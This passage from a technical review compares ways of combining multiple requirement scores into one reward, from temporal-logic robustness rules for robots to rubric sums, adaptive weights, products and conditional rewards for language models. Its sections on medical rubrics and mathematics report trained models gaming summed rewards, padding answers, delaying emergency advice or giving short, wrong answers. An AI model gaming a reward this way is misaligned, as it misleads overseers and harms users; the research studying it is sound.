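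Averaging shrinks the effect of a single violation as the number of requirements grows. A margin of −0.2 contributes −0.05 to the score if there are four requirements, −0.02 if there are ten and −0.002 if there are a hundred. The sign is still correct, but the size becomes misleading. If a robot with ten requirements hits somebody (a margin of −1) and meets the other nine, it scores −0.1. A robot that misses all ten by 0.11 scores −0.11, so AGM ranks the run with the collision higher. Averaging over time has the same effect, so one contact in a 1,000-step round scores −0.001. Anyone who sets an alarm threshold a little below zero to avoid nuisance alarms will miss that contact.

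The AGM score also jumps from 0 to about 0.44 when run A's distance margin rises from just below zero to just above it, because the three good margins then start to count. The slope of the score doesn't reflect this jump, so an optimiser that follows slopes can't account for it. In the wheeled-robot test by Gilpin and colleagues, AGM plans had an average robustness of −5.467, far worse than the other two rules, and the researchers never got an AGM plan through the narrow gap. They suspected that AGM has many local peaks, which would add to the difficulty of optimising a score that isn't smooth. They also used different software for AGM, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

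AGM has done better in planners that build and compare many candidate routes. In *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, Ahmad (2026) built AGM into a planner that grows a tree of possible movements. On a task with two regions and an obstacle, the search using standard robustness stalled at about −0.35, while two AGM versions reached 0.93 and 0.95.

### Why no rule has every good property

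Besides soundness, which concerns the sign of the score, three properties come up again and again in this literature.

- *Idempotence*: if all the margins are equal, the score equals that common value.
- *Smoothness*: the score has a slope in every direction at every point, and the slopes change without jumps.
- *Shadow-lifting*: if all the margins are equal and not zero, raising any one of them slightly raises the score.

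Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no rule can be sound, idempotent and smooth at once. The proof uses two requirements with margins x and y and a combined score f(x, y).

Suppose y is fixed at some positive value and x increases through zero. By soundness, f is negative while x is negative and stops being negative once x reaches zero. A smooth function cannot jump, so f(0, y) = 0. This holds for every positive y, however small, so f stays at zero as y increases from the point (0, 0). The slope of f in the y direction is therefore 0 at that point, and by the same reasoning so is the slope in the x direction.

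Near any point, a smooth function changes by approximately its x slope times the change in x plus its y slope times the change in y. So if both margins rise from 0 to a tiny amount ε, the score rises by 0·ε + 0·ε = 0 to first order. But idempotence requires f(ε, ε) = ε, so no such rule exists. The same argument works for any set of two or more requirements.

The argument also works with only half of soundness, the requirement that a positive score guarantees success. In that case, f(0, y) is at most 0, both slopes are at most 0, and the score still cannot rise by ε. A designer who wants to trust positive scores must give up either idempotence, as with log-sum-exp, or smoothness at some points, as with the minimum and AGM.

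One benefit of giving up idempotence is that a rule can have shadow-lifting and still give the same score however a team groups its requirements. The previous section mentioned a proof that no rule can do both, but that proof assumes idempotence. Log-sum-exp isn't idempotent. It has shadow-lifting, and its combined score doesn't depend on the grouping as long as every subteam uses the same sharpness.

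### A rule that can fall when a margin rises

Varnai and Dimarogonas looked for the best rule that the proof does not rule out. They kept soundness, idempotence and shadow-lifting, and relaxed smoothness so that the slopes may jump where two margins tie for lowest. They also required that the score lie between the lowest and highest margins, and that multiplying all the margins by a positive number multiply the score by the same number. This gives six properties, counting idempotence and independence from the order of the margins as one.

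Their rule starts from the lowest margin, r. For each requirement it computes zᵢ = (ρᵢ − r)/r, which measures how far that margin lies above the lowest one, relative to r. The score is

$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sum_i r\,e^{z_i}\,e^{\nu z_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu z_i}} & \text{if } r<0\\[8pt] 0 & \text{if } r=0\\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i \rho_i\,e^{-\nu z_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu z_i}} & \text{if } r>0\end{cases}$$

Both fractions are weighted averages in which the lowest margin has weight 1 and the other weights shrink the further their margins are above it. A larger ν brings the score closer to the minimum. When the run violates a requirement, the rule replaces each margin with r·e^(zᵢ), which is always negative, so success on other requirements can't make the score positive.

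Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any rule with all six properties, including this one, must sometimes lower the score when a margin goes up.

To see why, fix one margin at −1 and let the other, ρ, start at −1 and grow. At the start the score is −1, by idempotence. Shadow-lifting then makes it rise above −1. The remaining properties force it back down, in two steps:

1. Suppose one margin is close to zero and the other is well above it. Just below zero, the score is negative but no lower than the small margin, so it changes at most as fast as that margin does. Just above zero, the score is at least as large as the small margin, so it changes at least as fast. The slope may not jump here, because there is no tie for lowest, so it must be exactly 1. The score is then practically equal to the small margin.
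2. Now take the margins −1 and ρ, with ρ very large, and divide both by ρ. They become −1/ρ and 1. The lower one is close to zero, so by step 1 the score is about −1/ρ. Multiplying everything by ρ again gives a score of about −1.

So the score starts at −1, rises, and returns towards −1 as ρ grows without limit. It must fall somewhere along the way.

The effect appears in run B of the warehouse example. With ν = 3, raising the speed margin from −0.2 to −0.14 lifts the score from −0.2 to −0.1938. If the robot then fixes its speed completely, reaching a margin of 0.1, the score drops back to −0.1994. A learner guided only by this reward would leave the speed slightly wrong until the other requirements had caught up. Varnai and Dimarogonas consider this arguably desirable, because it encourages all the margins to rise more or less together.

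### Twenty-five runs per setting

They tested the rule on a deliberately simple problem. A simulated robot starts midway between two small circular regions and must visit each at least once every four seconds, using as little energy as possible. A learner might settle into either of two patterns of movement, but one requires the robot to travel 1.11 units in a second, and its top speed is 1 unit per second. The rule therefore has to steer the learner towards the feasible pattern.

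The learning algorithm tries random variations on its current controller and moves towards the better ones. In some settings, a second controller guided these trials weakly or strongly towards the right timing. Each setting had 25 runs, and the table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a feasible solution.

| Rule | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84 | 100 | 100 |
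| AGM | 48 | 28 | 92 |
| Six-property rule | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Among the successful runs, those with the six-property rule met the task 20 to 25 per cent sooner than those with the minimum. Without guidance, though, the minimum found a feasible solution in 21 runs and the six-property rule in 15. If the two rules were equally reliable, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that the minimum is more reliable.

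Under weak guidance, AGM succeeded in 7 of 25 runs, while both of the others succeeded in all 25, a gap too large to put down to luck. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest that the learning algorithm handles AGM's jumps poorly, and that AGM rewards improvements in individual margins too heavily, which draws the learner into the infeasible pattern. All of this evidence comes from one task with two regions.

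### Giving up soundness

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, took the other way out of the impossibility proof. They wanted a smooth reward with shadow-lifting, and they gave up soundness to get it. Their rule is called *smoothened summation-subtraction* (SSS):

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i \;-\; \delta\cdot\mathrm{erf}(\mu\delta)\right)$$

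Here δ is the gap between the highest and the lowest margin, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The rule is an average with a penalty for unevenness, inspired by the identity min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2, which is an average minus a penalty for the gap. In practice they also smooth δ with log-sum-exp, which changes the scores of runs B and C by less than 0.00001.

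These are the scores of the three warehouse runs under each rule, with a sharpness of 10 for log-sum-exp, ν = 3 for the six-property rule and μ = 0.3 for SSS.

| Run | Minimum | Log-sum-exp | AGM | Six-property rule | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (too close to a person) | −0.2 | −0.200 | −0.05 | −0.200 | 0.343 |
| B (breaks all four) | −0.2 | −0.339 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C (meets all four) | 0.1 | −0.039 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

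SSS gives run A the highest score in the table. The run's margins add up to 1.7, the gap δ is 1 and erf(0.3) is 0.329, so the score is (1.7 − 0.329)/4 = 0.343. High margins on speed, battery and punctuality offset the violation of the distance requirement, an effect called *compensation*.

Adjusting μ doesn't help. Singh and Saha's claim that the rule turns into the minimum as its parameters grow is true in general only for two requirements. Even with the largest possible penalty, where erf equals 1, run A scores (1.7 − 1)/4 = 0.175 and still beats run C.

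SSS and log-sum-exp err in opposite directions. SSS is positive whenever every margin is positive, so a negative score proves that the run violated at least one requirement. A positive score doesn't prove that the run met them all, because SSS can also be positive when a margin is negative. Log-sum-exp can instead give a negative score to a run that met every requirement.

Singh and Saha's table comparing the rules' properties has two wrong entries for log-sum-exp. They say log-sum-exp lacks shadow-lifting, but when four margins are equal, each contributes a quarter of the sum, so raising one by a tiny ε raises the score by ε/4. In run B, raising the speed margin by 0.01 lifts the score from −0.3386 to −0.3362. They also say the log-sum-exp score stays between the lowest and highest margins, but all of run B's margins are −0.2 and its score is −0.339.

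They wrongly say that AGM lacks this property. Their example has margins of −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90, and they report an AGM score of −2.01. That score is impossible because an average of shortfalls cannot be lower than the largest shortfall, which is −0.44 here. The original formula for "and" gives −0.44/3, or about −0.15. The next table has the corrected entries for requirements joined by "and".

| Rule | Sound | Idempotent | Smooth | Shadow-lifting | Between lowest and highest margin |
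|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Log-sum-exp | positive scores only | no | yes | yes | no |
| AGM | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Six-property rule | yes | yes | except at ties for lowest | yes | yes |
| SSS | negative scores only | very nearly | yes | yes | very nearly |

### Six simulated robots

SSS did very well on Singh and Saha's benchmarks. Singh and Saha trained controllers for six standard simulated robots, using each rule in turn to generate the reward. A typical formula, the one for the one-legged Hopper, requires its speed to exceed 0.5 at some point in the next 15 steps, and requires it to stay above a minimum height without tilting too far for 20 steps. They then tested each controller from 100 random starts. The table shows the average distance covered, with the number of safe episodes out of 100 in brackets. HalfCheetah cannot fall over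 and has no safety requirement.

| Robot | Minimum | Log-sum-exp | AGM | Six-property rule | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 111.9 | 406.3 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 (99) | 0.0 (0) | 12.7 (0) | 14.0 (100) | 17.3 (100) |
| Ant | 35.0 (99) | 0.3 (100) | 40.0 (100) | 38.6 (100) | 85.0 (100) |
| Walker | 8.6 (99) | −0.1 (0) | −0.1 (0) | −4.5 (94) | 18.7 (100) |
| Swimmer | −1.6 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 0.8 (100) | 0.1 (3) | 7.2 (99) |
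| Humanoid | 6.7 (99) | 2.3 (100) | 18.4 (100) | 7.9 (100) | 26.8 (100) |

All six robots went furthest when trained with SSS, and the SSS-trained robots were safe in 499 of the 500 episodes that had a safety requirement. Ant went more than twice as far with SSS as with any other rule, and Swimmer really swam only with SSS.

The comparison favours SSS in some ways, because Singh and Saha tuned its parameters on these same robots but took the other rules' values from earlier papers. Log-sum-exp was given a sharpness of 1, at which "always" over the Hopper's 21 time points can be wrong by ln(21), or about 3, while the margins are mostly below 1. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a sensible setting.

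The 100 starts also test only one finished controller, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs, which can be a lot. A second table in the same paper reports a distance of 416.1 instead of 541.9 for HalfCheetah after the same amount of training with SSS. That is below the six-property rule's 471.3. Training variation is a much less plausible explanation for the leads on Ant and Swimmer.

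### Does a reward need to be sound?

Singh and Saha argue that the sign of the score doesn't matter for training. A designer might write a specification so strict that no robot could meet it, they say, and training on it could still lead to good behaviour, even though the score never rises above zero. A looser specification would give that behaviour a positive score, but the robot would learn the same thing.

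This is partly right, since adding 1 to every score makes the minimum unsound without changing the order of any two runs. But the example doesn't describe an unsound rule, because soundness requires a negative score for a run that fails a strict specification. The danger with SSS is that a run that breaks a requirement can get a positive score, higher than that of a good run. Soundness rules this out as a side effect, because if every good run scores at least zero and every bad run scores less, no bad run can outrank a good one.

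Their own data also include a test of the claim about strict specifications. They trained the Hopper with SSS on four versions of its formula that differed only in the amount of forward progress required.

| Progress demanded | Distance covered | Safe episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.91 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20.67 | 100 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0 |

Asking for somewhat more produced a better robot, but asking for too much produced one that went nowhere and failed the safety requirement every time. Singh and Saha explain that the robot had to jump forward so fast that it fell, but it covered −0.02, so it hardly jumped forward at all. It probably fell over almost immediately, because its total on the simulator's built-in reward, which grows with every step the robot stays upright, was only 3, compared with 3,579 when the requirement was 0.5.

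The sign of the reward is a more likely explanation. In the standard version of this simulator, a fall ends the episode, so if every step earns a negative reward, the robot loses less by falling at once than by staying up. Adding a constant to every reward leaves unchanged which behavior earns the most reward only when all episodes have the same length. Here, continuing increases the total only if the remaining rewards add up to more than zero, so the sign matters for learning as well as for the overseer.

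The unsound reward did little harm on the other benchmarks, probably in large part because of the tasks themselves. A walking robot that falls stops making progress, so breaking the safety requirement also hurts it on the other requirement, and there is little to gain by compensation. SSS did trade away some safety margin for speed. On Walker, the average standard robustness was 0.59 with SSS and 0.71 with the minimum, though the SSS robot never broke the safety requirement. The warehouse robot, by contrast, can reach its destination sooner by passing close to people, and none of the six benchmarks has a shortcut like that. Singh and Saha used the standard minimum to count how many episodes were safe.

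## Weighted sums, products and conditional rewards

Without its penalty for unevenness, the SSS rule is a plain average. With a weight on each margin, the average becomes a *weighted sum*, the most common way to combine requirements when training language models:

$$R = w_1\rho_1 + w_2\rho_2 + \dots + w_m\rho_m$$

The weights act as exchange rates between requirements. If distance from people has a weight of 4 and punctuality a weight of 1, a gain of 0.4 on punctuality makes up for a loss of 0.1 on distance. With equal weights, run A averages 0.425, run C 0.1 and run B −0.2. Run A again ranks first, although its robot came too close to a person, because its other scores compensate.

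Raising the weight on distance shrinks the violations that good scores elsewhere can offset, but at any weight, a small enough violation can still be offset. If the other three requirements keep a weight of 1, run C overtakes run A once the distance weight passes 5.3. Even at a weight of 10, though, a robot that passes 1.8 metres from someone and scores 1 on everything else gets 2.0, while run C gets 1.3.

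Pass/fail scores behave better, because a violation cannot be arbitrarily small. If the distance requirement has more weight than all the others combined, a run that violates it always scores lower than a run that meets it. But training maximises the average over many runs, so better scores on other requirements can still offset occasional violations. Suppose distance has a weight of 4 and the other three requirements have 1 each. A robot that always keeps its distance but always arrives late averages 6. A robot that is always on time but gets too close to somebody in one run out of ten averages 6.6. The minimum has the same problem once training averages it over runs, so a designer who wants violations to be rare has to limit their frequency separately.

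### Policies that no weights select

Suppose training could produce three policies, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two requirements. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the policies' weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never has the highest sum.

Yet neither specialist beats the balanced policy on both requirements. All three policies lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that nobody can improve on one requirement without a loss on another. A weighted sum can select only policies where the front bulges outwards, and the balanced policy lies where it curves inwards. Ranking policies by the lower of their two scores would select the balanced policy, which gets 0.45 while the specialists get 0.

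If only the long-run average matters, as it may for energy use, the sum correctly ranks the balanced policy below the specialists. A robot that tosses a coin before each run to choose which specialist to follow averages 0.5 on both requirements, compared with 0.45 for the balanced policy. But the coin-tossing robot scores 0 on one requirement in every run, so the average is the wrong measure for a requirement that must hold each time.

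The example also shows why tuning weights can be frustrating. Training favours one specialist at w = 0.49 and the other at w = 0.51, with no compromise between them.

### Checklists as rewards

For open-ended answers, the scores in the sum often come from a *rubric*, a checklist for one particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a reference answer for each prompt and had it write 7 to 20 items. Another model, the *judge*, decides which items an answer meets. The reward is the total weight of those items divided by the total weight of all the items. Essential items weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while items about avoiding a common pitfall weigh 0.9.

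One of their rubrics is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that satisfies every other item but recommends 600 milliequivalents scores 0.81, while one that gives the safe dose but skips two of the important explanations scores 0.74.

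The instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential item as one whose absence makes the answer invalid, but leaving one out lowers the sum by only 19 per cent.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried replacing the formula with a single holistic grade, giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a score from 1 to 10. They trained a model with seven billion parameters in medicine and in science, and the holistic grade gave the strongest results overall. It beat a judge's grade without a rubric by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench and by up to 7 per cent on the science test GPQA-Diamond. The weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but they found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune. In a smaller medical comparison, the score was 23.9 per cent with a plain grade, 31.7 with a reference answer and 35.9 with a rubric. All the rubric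 rewards in that comparison were holistic grades, so the gain is evidence for using rubrics but not for or against adding up their items.

The holistic grade is harder to oversee because nobody can write down how the judge weighs a wrong dose against a missing explanation, or check that it weighs them the same way each time.

Designers who keep the sum have to decide what the judge should return for each item, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats as a separate choice from the weights. The judge can return yes or no, a grade, or its probability that the answer meets the item. A confident judge produces probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they give little more information than yes or no.

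### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of compensation in a language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, then graded it in two ways. *Coverage* is the usual HealthBench score, which measures how much of a case's own checklist an answer satisfies. *Appropriateness* is based on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

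Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, less than the change of about 1 point from a harmless paraphrase. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. Deleting the key recommendation and naming one more relevant item could therefore raise the reward by about six points.

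Length doesn't seem to explain the low appropriateness score. The trained model wrote four times as much as before, but a variant with answers 42 per cent shorter scored 27.1, hardly better. Changing the weights didn't help either (25.3). Imitating good answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data were not the cause. Language models did all the grading, but two judges from different model families, comparing answers without a rubric, also chose the untrained medical model's answers, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

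The damage varied widely across the four domains compared. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, a gain the researchers could not fully explain. A weighted sum does the most harm when many items are easy to satisfy and one hard decision matters more than the rest.

### Short, tidy and wrong

Compensation is easier to follow step by step in mathematics, where requirements are easier to check. Yuan and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B on the sum of three scores between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Over five steps, accuracy collapsed while the sum rose. The score for correct answers, the requirement that mattered, fell by 0.168, but the combined score for the two easy requirements, format and length, rose by 0.696, from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

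The model had learned to write short, tidy, wrong answers. Such an answer scores 2 out of 3, twice as much as a correct answer that is neither short nor tidy.

Recovery then becomes difficult, because the algorithm samples eight answers per problem and can reinforce a correct answer only if it samples one. Accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090 over those five steps. If every problem were equally hard, the chance of all eight answers being wrong would have risen from about 9 per cent to 47 per cent. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes both percentages higher.

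The table shows average results on three sets of test problems after training. AMRP is the method Yuan and colleagues propose, and DRBO is an earlier method from 2025 that also changes the weights during training.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
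| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Fixed weights lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, and AMRP raised it by nearly 5. But on the paper's overall score, in the last column, AMRP ranks behind every other trained model, including the one with fixed weights. That score is a plain mean, so it has the same flaw the paper is about. AMRP is the best method in the table for someone who wants correct answers, but that judgment treats accuracy as more important than the other two measures.

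Fixed weights did not always cause a collapse. They raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started out weaker, from 8.49 to 15.87, while AMRP raised it to 18.60. When Qwen3-4B was trained with PPO, another training algorithm, it scored 54.34 under fixed weights, close to where it began.

Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Accuracy improved to 45.92, still ten points below the untrained model. Under those weights, a correct answer that fails on both format and length scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that meets both requirements. Accuracy needs more than half the total weight for every correct answer to outrank every wrong one, and in this experiment it had exactly half.

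### Weights that change during training

AMRP (adaptive multi-reward projection) keeps the sum but recalculates its weights as training goes on. By default, it does the following after every step:

1. Update a running average of each score, along with its spread and its latest change.
2. Compute a *shortfall* factor, which is large if a score lags behind the average of all the scores.
3. Compute a *volatility* factor, which is 1 plus the spread divided by the running average.
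4. Compute a *progress* factor, which is large if a score has stalled or fallen.
5. Multiply the three factors for each requirement, then rescale the results so that the weights average 1.

The shortfall factor is ln(1 + e^(5g)), where g is the average of all the scores minus the score in question. Suppose three pass/fail scores have steady averages of 0.2 for accuracy, 0.9 for format and 0.9 for length. The new weights are then 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 for each of the others. A correct answer that fails on format and length now scores 2.73, while a wrong answer that passes on both scores 0.27.

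On questions that require citations, fixed weights again raised the easier score but lowered correctness on one of two benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B on ELI5, a set of requests for long explanations, citation quality rose from 38.99 to 44.62 while correctness fell from 22.17 to 18.00. AMRP reached 59.51 for citation quality and 23.50 for correctness. In open-ended conversation, scored on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, AMRP gained only half a point over fixed weights. Those three scores mostly rise and fall together, so there were few trade-offs between them.

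None of the experiments included a safety score, and Yuan and colleagues leave safety training to future work. Extending the method to safety calls for caution. Suppose a model gives safe answers 99 per cent of the time and helpful ones 50 per cent of the time. If neither score has changed recently, the same formulas give safety a weight of 0.17 and helpfulness 1.83, so a helpful, unsafe answer would receive about ten times as much reward as a safe, unhelpful one. The method gives less weight to a requirement with a high average score, and when failures are rare, the average is high from the start, even if those failures are serious.

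Other adaptive methods differ mainly in how they decide which requirements need more weight. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close each rubric item is to its maximum, giving more influence to the better answers in a batch, and multiplies the item's weight by roughly the square of the remaining distance. An item at 50 per cent of its maximum gets 25 times the multiplier of an item at 90 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on hard items was 47.4 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent under fixed weights, and the pass rate on easy items was almost the same (88.2 compared with 88.6). The best Focal Reward variant beat the best fixed rule in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

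An item that no answer meets also has much room for improvement, but giving it weight doesn't help training, because every answer scores the same on it. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead give more weight to the items on which the model's current answers differ. Their method beat fixed rubric weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

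Changing weights make the combined signal harder to monitor. A rise in reward from 1.8 one week to 1.9 the next may reflect better answers or merely different weights. Tyagi and colleagues avoid this by evaluating with the human weights and using the adapted ones only for training.

### Multiplying the scores

Adaptive weights change how much a gain in one score can offset a loss in another, but the scores are still added. Multiplying the scores instead makes the reward zero whenever any one of them is zero, however high the others are.

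A product acts as a veto only if each score is exactly zero when the behaviour breaks that requirement. Multiplying the warehouse robot's signed margins gives run B 0.0016, run C 0.0001 and run A −0.048. Run B scores highest despite breaking all four requirements, because its four negative margins multiply to a positive number. Rescaling each margin to lie between 0 and 1, with the limit at 0.5, fixes this, but high scores on some requirements can still offset a failure on another. Run A, which breaks a requirement, then scores 0.216, compared with 0.092 for run C.

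NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving systems that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines vetoes with a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and ½ if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The bracket is a weighted sum of progress along the route (EP), a check that no collision was imminent (TTC) and comfort (C). A car that causes a crash with a pedestrian scores zero however far it gets. But the check for imminent collisions is inside the sum, so a comfortable car that makes full progress and fails that check scores 7/12, the same as a safe, comfortable car that makes no progress. Moving a requirement from the bracket to the front of the formula matters more than any change to the weights.

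*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An answer with a safety score of 0 therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is. A model can still get a good reward on a risky question by giving the harmless part of an answer, whereas older training had mostly taught models to comply or refuse.

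Multiplication is symmetrical, however, so a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0 also gets a reward of 0, and the reward alone doesn't favor it over the dangerous answer. Higher helpfulness can also still make up for lower safety when neither score is 0. For example, a safety score of 0.5 with a helpfulness score of 1 gets the same reward as a safety score of 1 with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

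Rubrics can use products in the same way. The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to sort the checklist into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, examining the patient and deciding what to do next. The reward adds up the weights of only those groups in which the answer meets every item. Suppose a group has three independent items that the model meets with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under a plain sum with equal weights, a small improvement on any item raises the expected reward by the same amount. Under grouping, the expected reward rises by 0.81 times the group's weight per unit of probability gained on the hard item, and by 0.18 times the weight on an easy one.

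Grouping the items without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Having the judge give one grade for the whole checklist did about as well on appropriateness, at 36.7.

All of these are far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the addition across groups, which still lets one group compensate for another. But appropriateness was only 36.9 when they merged all the groups into one, which removed that kind of compensation, so this result counts against their explanation. More of the gap probably comes from what the rubrics leave out. Their editing tests show that correct but unrequested material still earns reward, and a product cannot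 penalize a fault that no rubric item describes.

### Scores that count only on a condition

A conditional reward makes one score count only if another passes. Touvron, Martin and colleagues described an early version in 2023, which Meta used to train its Llama 2 chatbots. Meta used one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. The training reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

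The switch prevents helpfulness from offsetting a very low safety score, but it also creates some odd rankings. On an ordinary prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a much safer one, with safety of 0.5 and helpfulness of 0.05, earns 0.05. Above the threshold, the safety score doesn't affect the reward, so 0.16 is treated the same as 0.99.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared making one reward conditional on another with changing the rewards' weights. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments), with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. In the conditional version, the model received the length reward only if its answer was also correct.

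| Answer | Equal weights | Length weight 0.25 | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and the small changes did not always go in the expected direction. The model clearly wrote more long answers only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model will optimize a much easier reward almost regardless of its weight. The condition loosened the length limit more than any of these weights did. With the condition in place, lowering the length weight had a steady, predictable effect.

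The gain in accuracy depended on the training algorithm. The researchers used standard GRPO and their own GDPO, which rescales each reward separately before adding them. On AIME competition problems, the condition raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent with GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent with GDPO. It also made over-long answers more common, raising their share from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent with GRPO and from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent with GDPO, though the untrained model had exceeded the limit 85.6 per cent of the time. On the other four test sets, the condition made GRPO slightly less accurate on three and left it unchanged on one, while GDPO improved on two, lost 0.4 points on one and was unchanged on the other. These results support the claim that a condition makes the model put the important requirement first fairly well for GDPO, but poorly for GRPO.

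### Below the gate

Products with a zero factor and conditional rewards both act as gates, and they give every run that fails the gate the same score. Suppose the warehouse robot scores 0 if it breaks the distance limit and otherwise gets the average of its other three margins, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Run A scores 0. A robot that passes 1.99 metres from someone but otherwise has a perfect record also scores 0, as does a robot that runs somebody over.

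Near misses and disasters look the same to an overseer. In training, a robot that can no longer avoid breaking the two-metre limit gets no extra reward for braking. If all the sampled runs break the limit, the policy doesn't change, as under the all-or-nothing rule.

This loss of signal appeared in the medical experiment. When all the groups were merged, all answers to the same prompt received identical rewards in about two thirds of the batches, and coverage was lower than with several groups (33.5 against 35.0). Huang and colleagues compared fixed sums against a hard veto and the minimum score on six benchmarks, and the sums had higher average scores for all three models. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 58.0 with equal weights, 54.0 with the minimum and 53.7 with the veto.

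That result doesn't necessarily contradict the medical findings, because the benchmarks mostly measure overall quality, which is close to what a sum trains for. One of them, HealthBench, gave equal weights 47.0 and the veto 44.2. The HealthBench score is also the coverage measure that rose in the medical experiment while appropriateness collapsed. A veto may well reduce overall quality somewhat, but these benchmarks cannot show whether it prevented the failures it was meant to prevent.

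A designer can put some of the lost detail back. In the medical experiment, partial credit within each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, scoring 36.3 for appropriateness against 36.8 for all-or-nothing. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write code, using a length reward that counted only if the program passed every test. They then added a separate reward for running without errors, which a program could earn even if it failed the tests. With GRPO, adding this reward reduced the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests problems from 14.1 to 3.9 per cent. The share of tests passed rose slightly, from 63.2 to 65.6 per cent, but the share of over-long answers also rose, from 14.2 to 19.3 per cent.

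For the warehouse robot, the score for a run that fails at the gate can be its distance margin. A collision then scores −1, run A scores −0.2 and run C scores 0.55, and no run that breaks the distance limit can outrank one that keeps it. But run B, which breaks all four requirements, scores −0.2 too, because the distance margin shadows the other requirements in every run that fails at the gate, as happens with the minimum.

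## Pooling learned reward models

A robot's margin has a natural zero, such as two metres from a person or the lowest safe battery charge. A learned reward model's score does not, because training uses only the difference between two answers' scores. For each pair of answers to a prompt, it reduces the loss

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

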